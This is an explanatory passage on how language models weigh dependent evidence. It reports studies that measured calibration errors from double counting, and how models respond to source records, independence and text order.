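After giving both null reports, a model may add that it is "90% confident" that the paper faces no serious objection. That figure could be too high if the model treats the reports as independent. Telling the model to count evidence from the same source only once could correct this, but it can also introduce errors.

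Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction on problems with known answers. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each gave three reports about it. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how dependent a source's reports were on each other, from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (copies). They told the models these numbers, so every problem had an exactly correct probability.

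Suppose someone starts out undecided and one source gives three agreeing reports. The table shows how much evidence those reports provide together and how confident the person should be.

| Dependence between reports | Worth in independent reports | Correct confidence | Confidence if counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86.5% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% | 65% |
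| 1 | 1.00 | 65.0% | 65% |

Counting the reports once is right when they are copies but too cautious otherwise. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count once almost exactly in all 744 problems, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. That increase equals the rule's own error, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 problems, but its error fell by 0.014 because its original answers had been worse. The instruction increased Claude Haiku 5.5's error when the reports were independent and reduced it when they were copies.

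The two null reports are usually partly dependent. In the example of 1,000 papers, counting them as one report would give 62.5% confidence, and treating them as independent would give 77.3%. The right figure was 69.4%, so the two errors would be about the same size. Shao and colleagues told their models how dependent the reports were, but a model assessing Levy's paper lacks that information.

A model may also recognize dependence without taking it into account. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 scenarios in which sources disagreed, changing one feature of the evidence at a time. Several models could nearly always say which source had the better record, but they differed greatly in how much the record affected their decisions. When the researchers swapped the sources' records, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 100 percentage points, while Qwen3.8-27B's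 did not change.

The results for independence were just as varied. Changing whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. These disputes had no single correct answer, so a small effect was not necessarily a mistake. The order of the text also affected some models, shifting Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points. A model's stated confidence in a paper could therefore depend on which null report it wrote first.

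Explicit instructions on how to weigh evidence changed some of these models' behaviour considerably, but they can't tell a model how much the survey and the search depend on each other when nobody has measured it. A user should therefore treat the model's combined figure as a rough opinion. It is better to get the two reports separately, then estimate the added likelihood ratio from what the model tried and how likely it was to find something the survey missed.
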